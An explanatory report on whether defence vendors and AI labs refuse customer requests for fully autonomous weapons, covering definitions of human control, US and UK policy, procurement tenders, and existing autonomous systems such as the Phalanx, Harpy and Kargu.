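# Do defence companies refuse requests for fully autonomous weapons?

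## What is full autonomy in a weapon, and where is the human trigger?

A fully autonomous weapon can, once a person has activated it, select and attack a target with no further human decision. Companies sell armed forces most of what goes into such a weapon, including airframes, sensors, guidance software and, increasingly, general-purpose AI models. Some of these companies have announced limits on what they will sell. Do they refuse when a customer asks for full autonomy, and do they keep to that refusal?

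Company refusals matter because few other limits exist. No treaty bans these weapons. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement, and in November 2026 they gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. US policy requires reviews but does not ban the weapons. The remaining limits are red lines, the uses a vendor will not permit for any customer. A vendor here is any company that sells weapons, autonomy software or AI models to an armed force. A red line covers only one vendor's products, so a competitor can supply what that vendor refuses. A government's rule covers more vendors, but the government is also the buyer and can change the rule.

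Much of the public argument is confused because people mean different things by "autonomous weapon". A company can honestly deny selling autonomous weapons under one definition even if its products qualify under another.

### An attack, step by step

An attack by a small drone of the kind now common in Ukraine has several steps. Somebody searches by pointing a camera at ground where the enemy might be. Detection is noticing something that stands out from the background, classification is working out whether it is a tank or a tractor, and selection is choosing which tank to attack. A person with the authority to do so then approves the attack, and the drone steers to the target and strikes. Soldiers call this sequence a kill chain and divide it up in various ways. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) uses a common US version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

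People still do a lot of this by hand. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people involved in hitting one target with one drone in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The crew includes a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. An army short of people has an obvious reason to want software to do these jobs.

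Software can take over nearly every step. Automatic target recognition finds and classifies possible targets in sensor data. Terminal guidance steers the weapon over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, lists other such functions, including cueing possible targets to the operator, ranking the selected ones and timing the shot. It adds that the US military has deployed weapons that perform all of these functions autonomously. Full autonomy in the plain sense is therefore not new, but it now looks feasible in a wider range of places and against a wider range of targets.

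Approval differs from the other steps because its purpose is to make a person answerable for the attack, so a program cannot really take it over. A designer can only build the weapon to wait for approval or to proceed without it. That wait is the human trigger, the step at which a person must act before the weapon can attack a particular target.

With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack a target until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, it can attack unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or stops the attack. Only the first arrangement has a human trigger. A supervisor on the loop has a veto, which is weaker because the attack goes ahead if the supervisor reacts too slowly or is looking at a different screen.

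A veto also requires a working radio link between the operator and the drone. Losing that connection, often because of jamming, is called lost link. According to CSIS, most of today's drones then fall out of the sky or drift off course. A drone that can select and attack targets by itself carries on, so the person who was on the loop is now out of the loop without anyone changing a setting.

US targeting doctrine now treats a move from human-initiated to AI-initiated action as likely. A Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a version of the doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. That version contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates the action, with later ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop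 for critical operational decisions. The reply is compatible with the doctrine because it describes current practice, but it does not promise that the practice will continue.

### Seventeen seconds or twenty minutes

Two hypothetical drones show how much depends on where in the process a human makes the last decision. Their figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

Drone A sends its operator a picture of a vehicle. The operator marks the vehicle when the drone is 500 metres away, and terminal guidance then steers the drone towards it at 30 metres a second. The operator's last decision comes about 17 seconds before impact and concerns one object they have seen. Things can still go wrong in that time, since a person on foot can cover more than 20 metres, but the operator knows what the drone is aimed at and when it will arrive.

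The operator gives Drone B a search area, a description of the vehicles to attack and 20 minutes of flying time. Up to 1,200 seconds can therefore pass between the last human decision and the strike, about seventy times as long. At the same speed, the drone covers 36 kilometres. If its camera sees a strip 200 metres wide, it can search about seven square kilometres and any vehicles there. The operator has chosen the area, the period and the type of target, but no person has chosen the specific vehicle. Drone B is a loitering munition, a drone that can wait over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. Other loitering munitions wait for an operator's approval before they strike.

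Jamming after the last human decision doesn't change what drone A does, since it was going to finish the attack alone anyway, but it removes any human veto over drone B.

The longer gap matters most when a target's status can change. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A tank will still be a military object 20 minutes later. The ICRC therefore wants states to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and to prohibit those that target people. The draft that governments were considering in August 2026 contained neither rule.

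### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has had a policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with a human on the loop is autonomous under the directive. A semi-autonomous weapon is one meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. By these definitions, drone A is semi-autonomous and drone B is autonomous.

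Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase does not require a human trigger, though people often read it that way. A commander who studies the area, the likely traffic and the software's record before launching drone B is exercising judgment over the use of force, and the directive leaves room to argue that this is the appropriate level. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, notes that the words "human in the loop" did not appear in the department's policy. When the department reissued the directive in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

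The directive sets out which weapons need extra scrutiny. An office that wants to develop an autonomous weapon must take it through a senior review or show that it meets an exemption, such as the one for cyber weapons in the 2012 text. The department can also waive requirements, and *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text from the U.S. Congress, sets out a duty for the Secretary of Defense to give notice of waivers. None of this amounts to a ban, but the belief that there is one has persisted. A former official from the office that rewrote the policy recalled in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people in the Pentagon believed the rules forbade them.

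The misreading matters for vendors because a company that ties its own limit to Directive 3000.09 is relying on a review procedure that the customer runs and can amend. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* notes that OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the department refers to the directive.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, which gave the department 90 days to update the directive, until about 3 September, and ordered a review every year after that. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, mentions the update alongside a rule that no company may disable or modify an AI system that US forces depend on without prior approval. It is unclear whether the department issued the update. There seems to be no public report of a new text as of early December 2026, and Lundgren and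 Wood, in a draft dated 3 November, still give the 2023 wording as the department's definition. The department may be late, or it may have kept the new version to itself, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April. Any account of what the revision changed is a guess until a new text appears, so the 2023 wording is the one to go by for now.

### One weapon, several definitions

The Red Cross defines autonomous weapons in much the same way as the Pentagon. The ICRC (2016) defined an autonomous weapon as one with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning that it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. In its present position, the ICRC says that sensors trigger the strike when something matches a general "target profile", and that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place. Drone B fits this description. The Red Cross and the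 Pentagon would classify both invented drones the same way, but they disagree about what a state should forbid.

Other definitions differ quite sharply from these two. A missile that homes in on enemy radar transmitters is autonomous under the Pentagon's wording, and Lundgren and Wood observe that missile interceptors and even landmines are too. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which excludes radar-homing missiles. Under that definition, the ministry could truthfully state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any, whatever weapons it held. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the definition to make this denial possible. Britain has since softened the definition.

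The United States gave the UN expert group a good reason to avoid definitions like the old British one: a test of how clever the machine is goes out of date as machines improve. Asking whether people rely on the weapon to select and engage targets avoids that problem, but this broad test groups together weapons with very different risks. It can also give more than one answer for the same weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* explains that a gun that shoots down incoming rockets fits several of the Pentagon's categories, depending on the mode its crew has chosen.

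The word "select" is also ambiguous. The researcher Heather Roff asked, in an article for the Future of Life Institute, whether it means anything more than "detect". Sari (2026) argues that even a genuinely autonomous weapon never does all of the selecting, because the operator and the system both narrow down what it may attack. Whoever drew drone B's search area and typed in "tracked vehicles" did part of the selecting. This description seems right, but vendors can easily use it to claim that the operator selects the targets and the product merely finds them.

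The UN expert group closed much of that loophole when it adopted a working characterisation by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the chair, in a United Nations transcript of that day's session, the group understood the words "is capable of" to govern the whole text. A system's intended purpose is therefore irrelevant, and the group declined proposals to make it relevant. The chair also said that the characterisation covers a weapon that is given a class of targets and determines which of them to hit, which is different from a weapon aimed at a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves. States still disagreed about what follows from the wording. Turkey put on record that "control" does not require constant direct human control at every phase, and Russia, in the transcript of the United Nations' preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting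 Parties*, wanted each state to choose its own methods of control.

Vendors are better judged by what their weapons can do than by how customers use them, because vendors sell the capability and may never learn how an operator used it. Humans often remain in today's kill chains because the hardware is limited, but sometimes, Transformer reports, "just as a software choice". If a drone waits for approval only because of a setting, and the customer can change that setting, its maker has sold a fully autonomous weapon with a human trigger switched on. Companies that say they "keep a human in the loop" seldom make clear whether the weapon needs the human or only has a setting that requires one.

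The remaining dispute is about software used in the command post. Decision-support systems, which propose targets or plans to people who then order the strike by other means, are usually not considered weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* distinguishes autonomous weapons from such tools by their capacity to select targets without a human. In CSIS's paper, Bondar and Mande want the revised directive to cover any software agent that can select and engage targets, including one that commands other people's drones, because such software will increasingly make the decision to strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing terms. Bondar and Mande's position is stronger where the software's output goes straight to a drone. The older distinction still holds where a person reads the list of targets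 and gives the order, though it may mean little if that person has only a few seconds for each target.

### Three kinds of vendor

What a company can refuse depends on which part of the kill chain it supplies. Makers of whole weapons have the most say because they design the airframe and usually the control software, as the American drone makers AeroVironment and Anduril do. They can leave out the search-and-attack mode, or build the approval step so deep into the product that a customer would struggle to remove it.

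Suppliers of autonomy modules and software sell only part of a weapon, such as a guidance unit that a workshop bolts onto a cheap drone, a recognition program, or command software that directs many drones. The supplier controls its own code but has much less control over what somebody connects to it. In principle, somebody can combine target recognition from one company with terminal guidance from another to make a weapon with no human trigger, although neither company sells one.

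AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, which develop general-purpose models, are the newest sellers and the furthest removed from the strike itself. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. A model can help a drone kill without being on board, though a lab might conclude otherwise because these models mostly run in data centres. Drones of a kind already in use in Ukraine often pair a small vision model, running on a hobbyist's computer inside the drone, with heavier processing elsewhere, according to Transformer. The small model makes the split-second judgment about what is a target. The large one can do much of the work that brings the drone to that point, and a lab's promise that its model will never fire a weapon does not rule out any of that work.

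## Do customers ask vendors for full autonomy?

There is almost no public evidence of a named customer asking a named vendor for a fully autonomous weapon. Armed forces have published tenders and prizes that call for much more autonomy, but the main American and British examples keep some role for a person. Military doctrine and ministers' remarks go further towards full autonomy than the tenders do. Most of the record is made up of such remarks and claims about what rivals are building, which are weak evidence of what anyone has tried to buy.

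Evidence that customers ask for full autonomy is stronger the closer it is to a sale. A company has to answer a request from a known buyer, but it can ignore a tender sent to the whole market. Doctrine describes how officers should fight and is only indirect evidence of what they will buy. A minister's answer in an interview commits nobody to a purchase, and a company may respond to pressure from rivals or investors when no customer has asked for anything.

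The best evidence would be an executive's first-hand account of a government customer asking for the human decision to be removed from a weapon. No clear account of this kind from an American or British vendor seems to be public. That is only weak evidence that customers do not make such requests, because governments classify many weapon requirements. A vendor that hopes for another contract also has little reason to embarrass its customer by disclosing a request, and even less if it agreed.

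The nearest case to a customer asking for full autonomy is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, where both parties are known. The Pentagon wanted what Transformer calls unrestricted access to the company's models. That could have allowed it to use the models in a fully autonomous weapon, but a request for access is not an order for such a weapon.

### What published tenders ask for

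The best-known American tender is a prize for software to control drone swarms. On 13 January 2026 the US Navy, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) opened a contest worth up to $100 million. They wanted an "orchestrator", which the DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes as a layer of technology that turns a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines. It had to work with any make of vehicle and coordinate whole fleets. Companies had until 25 January to enter. Those selected would go through increasingly difficult sprints. Any company that failed a sprint would drop out, and the successful ones would move straight to follow-on contracts.

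Suppose a commander tells such a system to find an air-defence radar north of a river, stay clear of the town and finish before dark. The software has to pick drones that are close enough and carry the right sensors, divide the search area between them, set a boundary around the town, and reassign the work if the enemy shoots a drone down. None of this involves an attack. When a drone finds the radar, the software can send back a picture and wait for approval. But if the commander's order was to destroy the radar, a designer could have the software treat the order itself as approval. The last human decision would then be the order, given before anyone had found the target.

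The announcement leaves room for both designs because it calls for a great deal of autonomy without specifying who approves each target. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, DAWG's director, called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said this person must always understand what the system is doing and why. That is a weaker requirement than approval, since a supervisor on the loop could meet it. Donovan also wanted to "integrate effects at increased speed and tempo", and in military usage "effects" include strikes.

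Several AI companies entered the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI competed for the whole project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, while OpenAI limited its part to voice control. Musk had signed an open letter in 2015 urging the UN to ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI's part was not directly involved in firing weapons, although an order to strike could still pass through it. Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over red lines, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The company presumably thought it could take part without breaking its own limits, which suggests that it did not see the contest as a request for full autonomy.

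Google was among the successful entrants in a Pentagon drone swarm contest, but on 11 February it told the government that it would go no further. Bloomberg Law's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. This is one of the few documented cases of a company withdrawing from a specific military project on autonomy. It is not a documented refusal of full autonomy, because the reviewers may have objected to drone swarms in general rather than to weapons that fire without a human decision.

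The contest was due to last six months, so it should have ended by late summer. As of early December 2026, the organisers do not seem to have publicly announced a winner, though they may have moved the successful companies into follow-on contracts.

Britain has issued a comparable call to industry that is more explicit about the human role. It concerns the Digital Targeting Web, a programme to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. The government announced £1 billion for the programme in 2025, according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology research office. In the UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), the defence ministry asks companies to design for "machine-speed operations" and to build tools that identify targets automatically and present them to users. It also requires, in odd wording, that humans remain in the loop, "augmenting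 decision making rather than taking the decisions".

Read literally, the requirement makes humans the assistants and gives the decisions to the software. The drafters almost certainly meant the reverse, because in the accompanying scenario human operators check the software's output against the rules of engagement, and POST describes the web as decision support for human operators. The mistake is still awkward, since this requirement is supposed to protect the human decision.

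General Sir Richard Barrons, a retired officer who helped write Britain's 2025 defence review, described the web to MPs in July 2026 as a network managed by AI and "supervised by clever people". It would rank targets and allocate them to weapons, among other tasks. The campaign group Drone Wars UK quotes this evidence in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026). Barrons also said the purpose was to support decision-making, so he was not requesting full autonomy. However, "supervised" could mean having a person either in the loop or on the loop.

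### American doctrine and a new command

The revised US joint targeting doctrine states an interest in full autonomy more plainly than either tender. A new chapter on the future of targeting says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. The statement is conditional, and it appears in a manual on how to choose targets rather than in an order to a vendor. A company that supplies the Pentagon could still reasonably take it as a sign of what the department may want in a few years.

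The doctrine's support for AI is qualified. It states that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. An appendix warns that automation does not replace human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area whatever tool they use.

The Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The department can decide which decisions count as "critical". The second claim is hard to reconcile with CNAS's observation that the US military has already deployed weapons that perform every targeting function autonomously, unless the official did not count those weapons' software as AI.

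A new organisation may turn this interest into purchases. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at Quantico, Virginia. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Each service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

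The team building the command has a year to do it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets these dates:

- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- 31 December 2026: confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers, including powers over acquisition.
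- 7 January 2027: send the president a nominee for commander.
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability.

Congress must authorise a new combatant command. If it does not, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

Despite its name, the command's approved mission is mostly about numbers and cost. The memo refers to "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means making the enemy spend more than you do. None of this requires full autonomy, because a pilot on the ground can fly an unmanned aircraft. The mission statement also doesn't include a rule about who approves a strike. The command matters to vendors because a single headquarters with its own buying powers could set one requirement for drones across the force, and that requirement could either include or omit a rule that a person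 must fire the weapon.

The US budget request for 2027 includes $54 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated" systems, according to a Guardian report summarised in Mail.ru's *Будущему оружию с искусственным интеллектом потребовался моральный кодекс*. That figure combines drones that people fly with drones that fly themselves. It shows the size of the market, but not how much of the money would pay for weapons that choose their own targets.

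### The British debate

In the summer of 2026, British policy had no rule that a person must approve each target, although some press accounts suggested that Britain was about to drop one. The defence ministry's 2022 document, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Depending on the context, that could mean an operator approving a particular tank or, arguably, a commander approving a search area in advance.

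The debate grew quickly after Al Carns, the armed forces minister, attended a drone industry summit in Riga, Latvia, in late May. He told Charles Clover of the Financial Times that he always says there must be a human in the loop. He added that forces must be able "to take the human out of the loop when required", since adversaries would not care about having one. Clover's article, *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, also reported that some unnamed officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Carns maintained that his own view was consistent with government policy.

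Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) repeated the remark about adversaries but attributed it to one of several "UK defense officials" rather than to a minister, and left out the minister's opening statement that there must be a human in the loop. The minister made the remark to a newspaper after an industry event in Latvia, not in an announcement to Parliament.

In March, the UK Ministry of Defence was asked in Parliament whether AI companies under contract could be legally required to run fully autonomous lethal operations. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, replied on 23 April, in the written answer *Armed Forces* (2026), that the department "does not compel companies outside of contracts". That leaves open what a contract could require. He also said the department rules out autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement. This policy would stop the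 ministry from asking for a weapon with no human involvement, but it would not guarantee that a human fires the weapon.

On 5 June Baroness Helic, a Conservative peer, pressed the government in the House of Lords on whether it was committed to meaningful human control over lethal force (Langford, 2026, *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment, peer warns*). POST uses the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe British policy, but the ministry's own wording is looser. Drone Wars UK called the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness" in a comment published by Computer Weekly. That is slightly unfair, because the ministry's wording does rule something out, but a vendor could not tell from it whether a weapon has to wait for approval.

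Some people in Britain have become more open to autonomous weapons. In 2014, David Omand, a former head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, led a commission that doubted whether such weapons could safely distinguish civilians from combatants. After Carns spoke, Omand told the Guardian, in the interview that Mail.ru summarised, that he now thinks a machine could attack lawful targets, including people, in a way that reflects sound moral considerations. He still wants some form of human control.

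The official wording has not changed, although the new government has "doubled down on its ambitions for AI" in the armed forces, according to Cole and Wilkinson (2026) in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. After Britain joined the UN consensus on preparing an instrument, Pollard again called for context-appropriate human involvement in answer to another parliamentary question, UA.News reported in *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

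If the ministry put Carns's sentence in a tender, vendors would have to supply a fully autonomous weapon with a human trigger that users can switch off. There is no sign so far that the ministry has published such a requirement.

### Why armed forces want more autonomy

Armed forces give several reasons for wanting more autonomy, and most of them stop short of requiring the removal of the human trigger.

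**Jamming** is the most practical reason for full autonomy. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control, and Pollard has cited the need to operate in "contested and access-denied environments". If a person chose the target before the link dropped, terminal guidance can already steer the drone to it. Full autonomy helps when jamming covers the area where the drone still has to find a target. Without it, the drone comes back or crashes without attacking.

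A shortage of soldiers is a good reason to automate most of the work in a drone attack, but not to automate the approval of targets. CSIS counts three to six people for each drone attack, so a force that wants a hundred drones attacking at once would need 300 to 600 people. If software took over the flying, the sensors and the planning, and one person approved targets for ten drones, the force would need ten people. Automating their job as well would free very few people compared with the hundreds already freed. The exception is a large attack in which many drones find targets in the same minute and one person can't keep up.

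One argument for full autonomy is **speed**. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to find a target and arrange a strike, plus one minute for a person to approve it. Approval takes about five percent of the total time. If software cuts everything else to one minute, approval takes half, and a commander who wants to go faster still will look to shorten or remove it next. Lord Craig of Radley, a former head of the British armed forces, said in the Lords debate that the jet age compressed geography and AI is compressing decision-making. The argument is strongest for defence against incoming missiles, which arrive in seconds or minutes and are plainly weapons. It is much weaker for strikes on a parked vehicle that will still be there after someone has looked at the picture.

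Carns's remark and the American doctrine both express a fear that adversaries will adopt full autonomy first. Transformer compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players: everyone might be better off if nobody built these weapons, but no state trusts the others to hold back. Governments can buy them out of fear before they know what an adversary has. The Financial Times reports that Russia is thought to use its Lancet drones to strike autonomously, though the level of human involvement is unclear. A government facing that uncertainty may want to keep full autonomy in reserve, as Carns described, without planning to use it routinely.

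Companies face similar pressure from each other. The swarm contest continued after Google left, and a vendor that refuses can expect a competitor to take its place. Some vendors also promote autonomous weapons themselves. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive whose companies supply drones to Ukraine, has described an ideal defence with one layer of drones for surveillance and another for bombing. Investors probably add to the pressure, since Transformer cites an estimate of almost $18 billion for a year's spending on autonomous weapons. Their influence is harder to document, and it isn't evidence that customers asked for full autonomy.

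### Buyers who want to keep a human decision

Commanders have self-interested reasons to keep control of their weapons. A weapon that picks the wrong target wastes ammunition and can kill the people it was meant to protect, and the commander has to answer for the strike. Semafor quoted a senior US special operations officer urging troops to make sure that AI uses violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

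An accident in Latvia shows what worries them. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit a Latvian one instead. Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that people in the Latvian military had discussed another theory, that the drones locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly after jamming disrupted them. Nobody has publicly confirmed this. If jamming did lead the drones to pick the wrong target, the same problem that makes autonomy attractive helped cause the failure, and buyers can't assume that autonomy solves it.

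An army can ask for a lot of autonomy and still want a person to approve every target. It might order drones that navigate without satellites, recognise vehicles, divide a search area among themselves and steer themselves for the last 500 metres. None of these features requires the weapon to attack a target that nobody has approved. A vendor could supply all of them without ever receiving, or refusing, a request for full autonomy.

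The same purchases can still bring a customer close to full autonomy. If the human trigger on these drones is a setting the customer can change, the customer doesn't need to ask the vendor for full autonomy. The customer can also keep the trigger but give the people who approve strikes very little time to decide. Before the American strikes on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets within days, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Drone Wars UK. One of the strikes hit a primary school in Minab and killed at least 157 people, most of them children. Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel had relied too much on the AI in the Maven Smart System, the targeting software, and had expected it to flag outdated information. How far the software was to blame remains disputed, and more than six months later the Pentagon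 had not published its own report. Maven is a decision-support system, so a vendor can supply software of this kind without breaking a promise never to build an autonomous weapon.

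## Which weapons on sale can already fire without a human trigger?

Armed forces can already buy weapons that fire without a human trigger. The oldest ones shoot down missiles or home in on radars, and their makers advertise the autonomy. Newer attack drones recognise targets with a camera, and their makers tend to offer full autonomy as an option or describe it ambiguously. A vendor that promises never to supply a fully autonomous weapon is refusing to sell something that other vendors have sold for decades, at least for use against some targets.

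### Guns that shoot down missiles

The Phalanx is a 20-millimetre warship gun that fires at anti-ship missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. It searches for threats, identifies the dangerous ones, tracks them, shoots and checks whether it has hit. An older US Department of Defense fact sheet, *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, lists firing and ceasing fire among the steps it performs automatically. The US Navy tested the gun at sea in 1977, and production began in 1978. A General Dynamics sales brochure, *PHALANX Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), gives a total of more than 850 systems for 24 nations.

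The gun fires without approval because there is hardly any time to ask for it. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second and the ship first detects it three kilometres away, it will hit in ten seconds. A sailor who needs five seconds to read a screen and press a button uses half of that time, and the gun still has to destroy the missile far enough away that the wreckage misses the ship. The crew therefore decides earlier, by switching the gun to automatic, and after that can only stop it from firing.

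Governments have long accepted this arrangement, partly because of the limits on such weapons. In 2021 the ICRC told them that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for short periods, under close supervision and in restricted areas without civilians. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the ICRC's website, reprints the statement. A Phalanx defending a ship against missiles meets all these conditions.

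American policy makes a similar allowance. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), exempts some supervised autonomous weapons from senior review. To qualify, a weapon must attack "materiel targets", meaning objects, and must defend places or vehicles against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers. The 2012 version excluded people explicitly, allowing such defences "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Neither version bans autonomous weapons that target people, but such weapons don't qualify for this exemption.

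Weapons that target objects can still kill people. According to the US Navy, the Phalanx automatically engages missiles and high-speed aircraft, which may have pilots. The current version can also fire at helicopters and small boats. The manufacturer, RTX, says in *Last line of defense* that this version has control stations where operators can identify a target before the gun engages it, but does not describe this check as compulsory. The US Army uses the same gun on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, which have nobody inside.

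### Loitering munitions that hunt radars

The Harpy, made by the state-owned company Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), flies over an area, listens for the emissions of air-defence radars and dives onto a radar it finds. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and claims over 40 years of field experience. IAI's website adds that customers can launch it without knowing where the target is. Neither source mentions an approval step, so full autonomy appears to be the standard mode. The American company Palladyne AI also offers the Harpy, and its *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* advertises that the weapon can "autonomously detect and strike" emitting targets.

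The Harpy lacks most of the limits that make the Phalanx easy to accept. It can stay over an area for up to nine hours, according to an article from The Verge that Rešlová reprints, and it attacks far from the people who launched it. It is still limited to one type of target, radars. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst quoted in that article, remarked that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack. This is a good reason to trust the sensor to distinguish a radar from a child, but the sensor can't detect whether a child is standing next to the radar.

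IAI has since sold a smaller weapon, the Mini Harpy, with a much wider range of targets. It has a camera as well as a radar seeker, so it can attack targets that emit no radar signals. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement" of stationary and moving targets "of all types", and lists a "Man in the Loop" as a way to avoid collateral damage. IAI's product page presents human control and autonomy as alternatives, with "Fully Autonomous operation as an option".

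IAI gave the operator more prominence when it launched the Mini Harpy than it does in its current sales material. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* quotes a company statement promising control "up to the last moment", including the power to call off an attack. Both descriptions can be accurate if the customer chooses the mode, but then the customer may decline the human trigger. IAI does not explain whether the autonomous option works with the camera or only with the radar seeker. "All types" probably refers to military equipment, but the sales text does not exclude people.

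### The Kargu's changing description

The Turkish state-owned company STM makes the Kargu, an attack drone of about seven kilograms that one soldier can carry and operate. *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (sUAS News, November 2020) carried STM's sales text, which offered "both autonomous and manual modes" and an "Autonomous and Precise Hit". STM also gave a person as an example of a target at the time, in wording quoted by The Verge.

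The Kargu-2 drone became the best-known case of a weapon that might have attacked people without human control after a UN panel of experts reported on its use in Libya in March 2021. The panel said that forces of Libya's UN-backed government had pursued retreating enemy troops in 2020 with drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that any of them had attacked in that mode. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone.

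Turkish officials and the company denied the story. Military sources told Al-Monitor that the drones flew themselves to the area and that operators then decided whether to strike (*Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'*, 2021). STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, also said that an operator has to press a button, the EurAsian Times reported. Demir, another Turkish official, denied that an autonomous attack had taken place but acknowledged that Turkey had the technology to field that capability (TurDef, *Demir Denies UN Report*).

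None of these statements settles what happened. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), considers it impossible to tell whether the strike was autonomous, partly because a drone looks the same from the ground in either mode. It is sceptical of both boastful sales copy and official denials. The Libya case is reasonable evidence that a customer may have had an autonomous mode available, but it does little to show that a machine chose to kill a person.

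STM then changed its description of the weapon. Its brochure *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, which appears to date from August 2021, attributes the strike entirely to the operator, "in line with the Man-in-the-Loop principle". STM's current product page, *KARGU*, uses the same wording and describes only navigation as fully autonomous. Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026), in *AI*, still attribute to STM the claim that the Kargu can strike fully autonomously, but the product page does not support this. STM may have removed the autonomous mode, disabled it or stopped advertising it.

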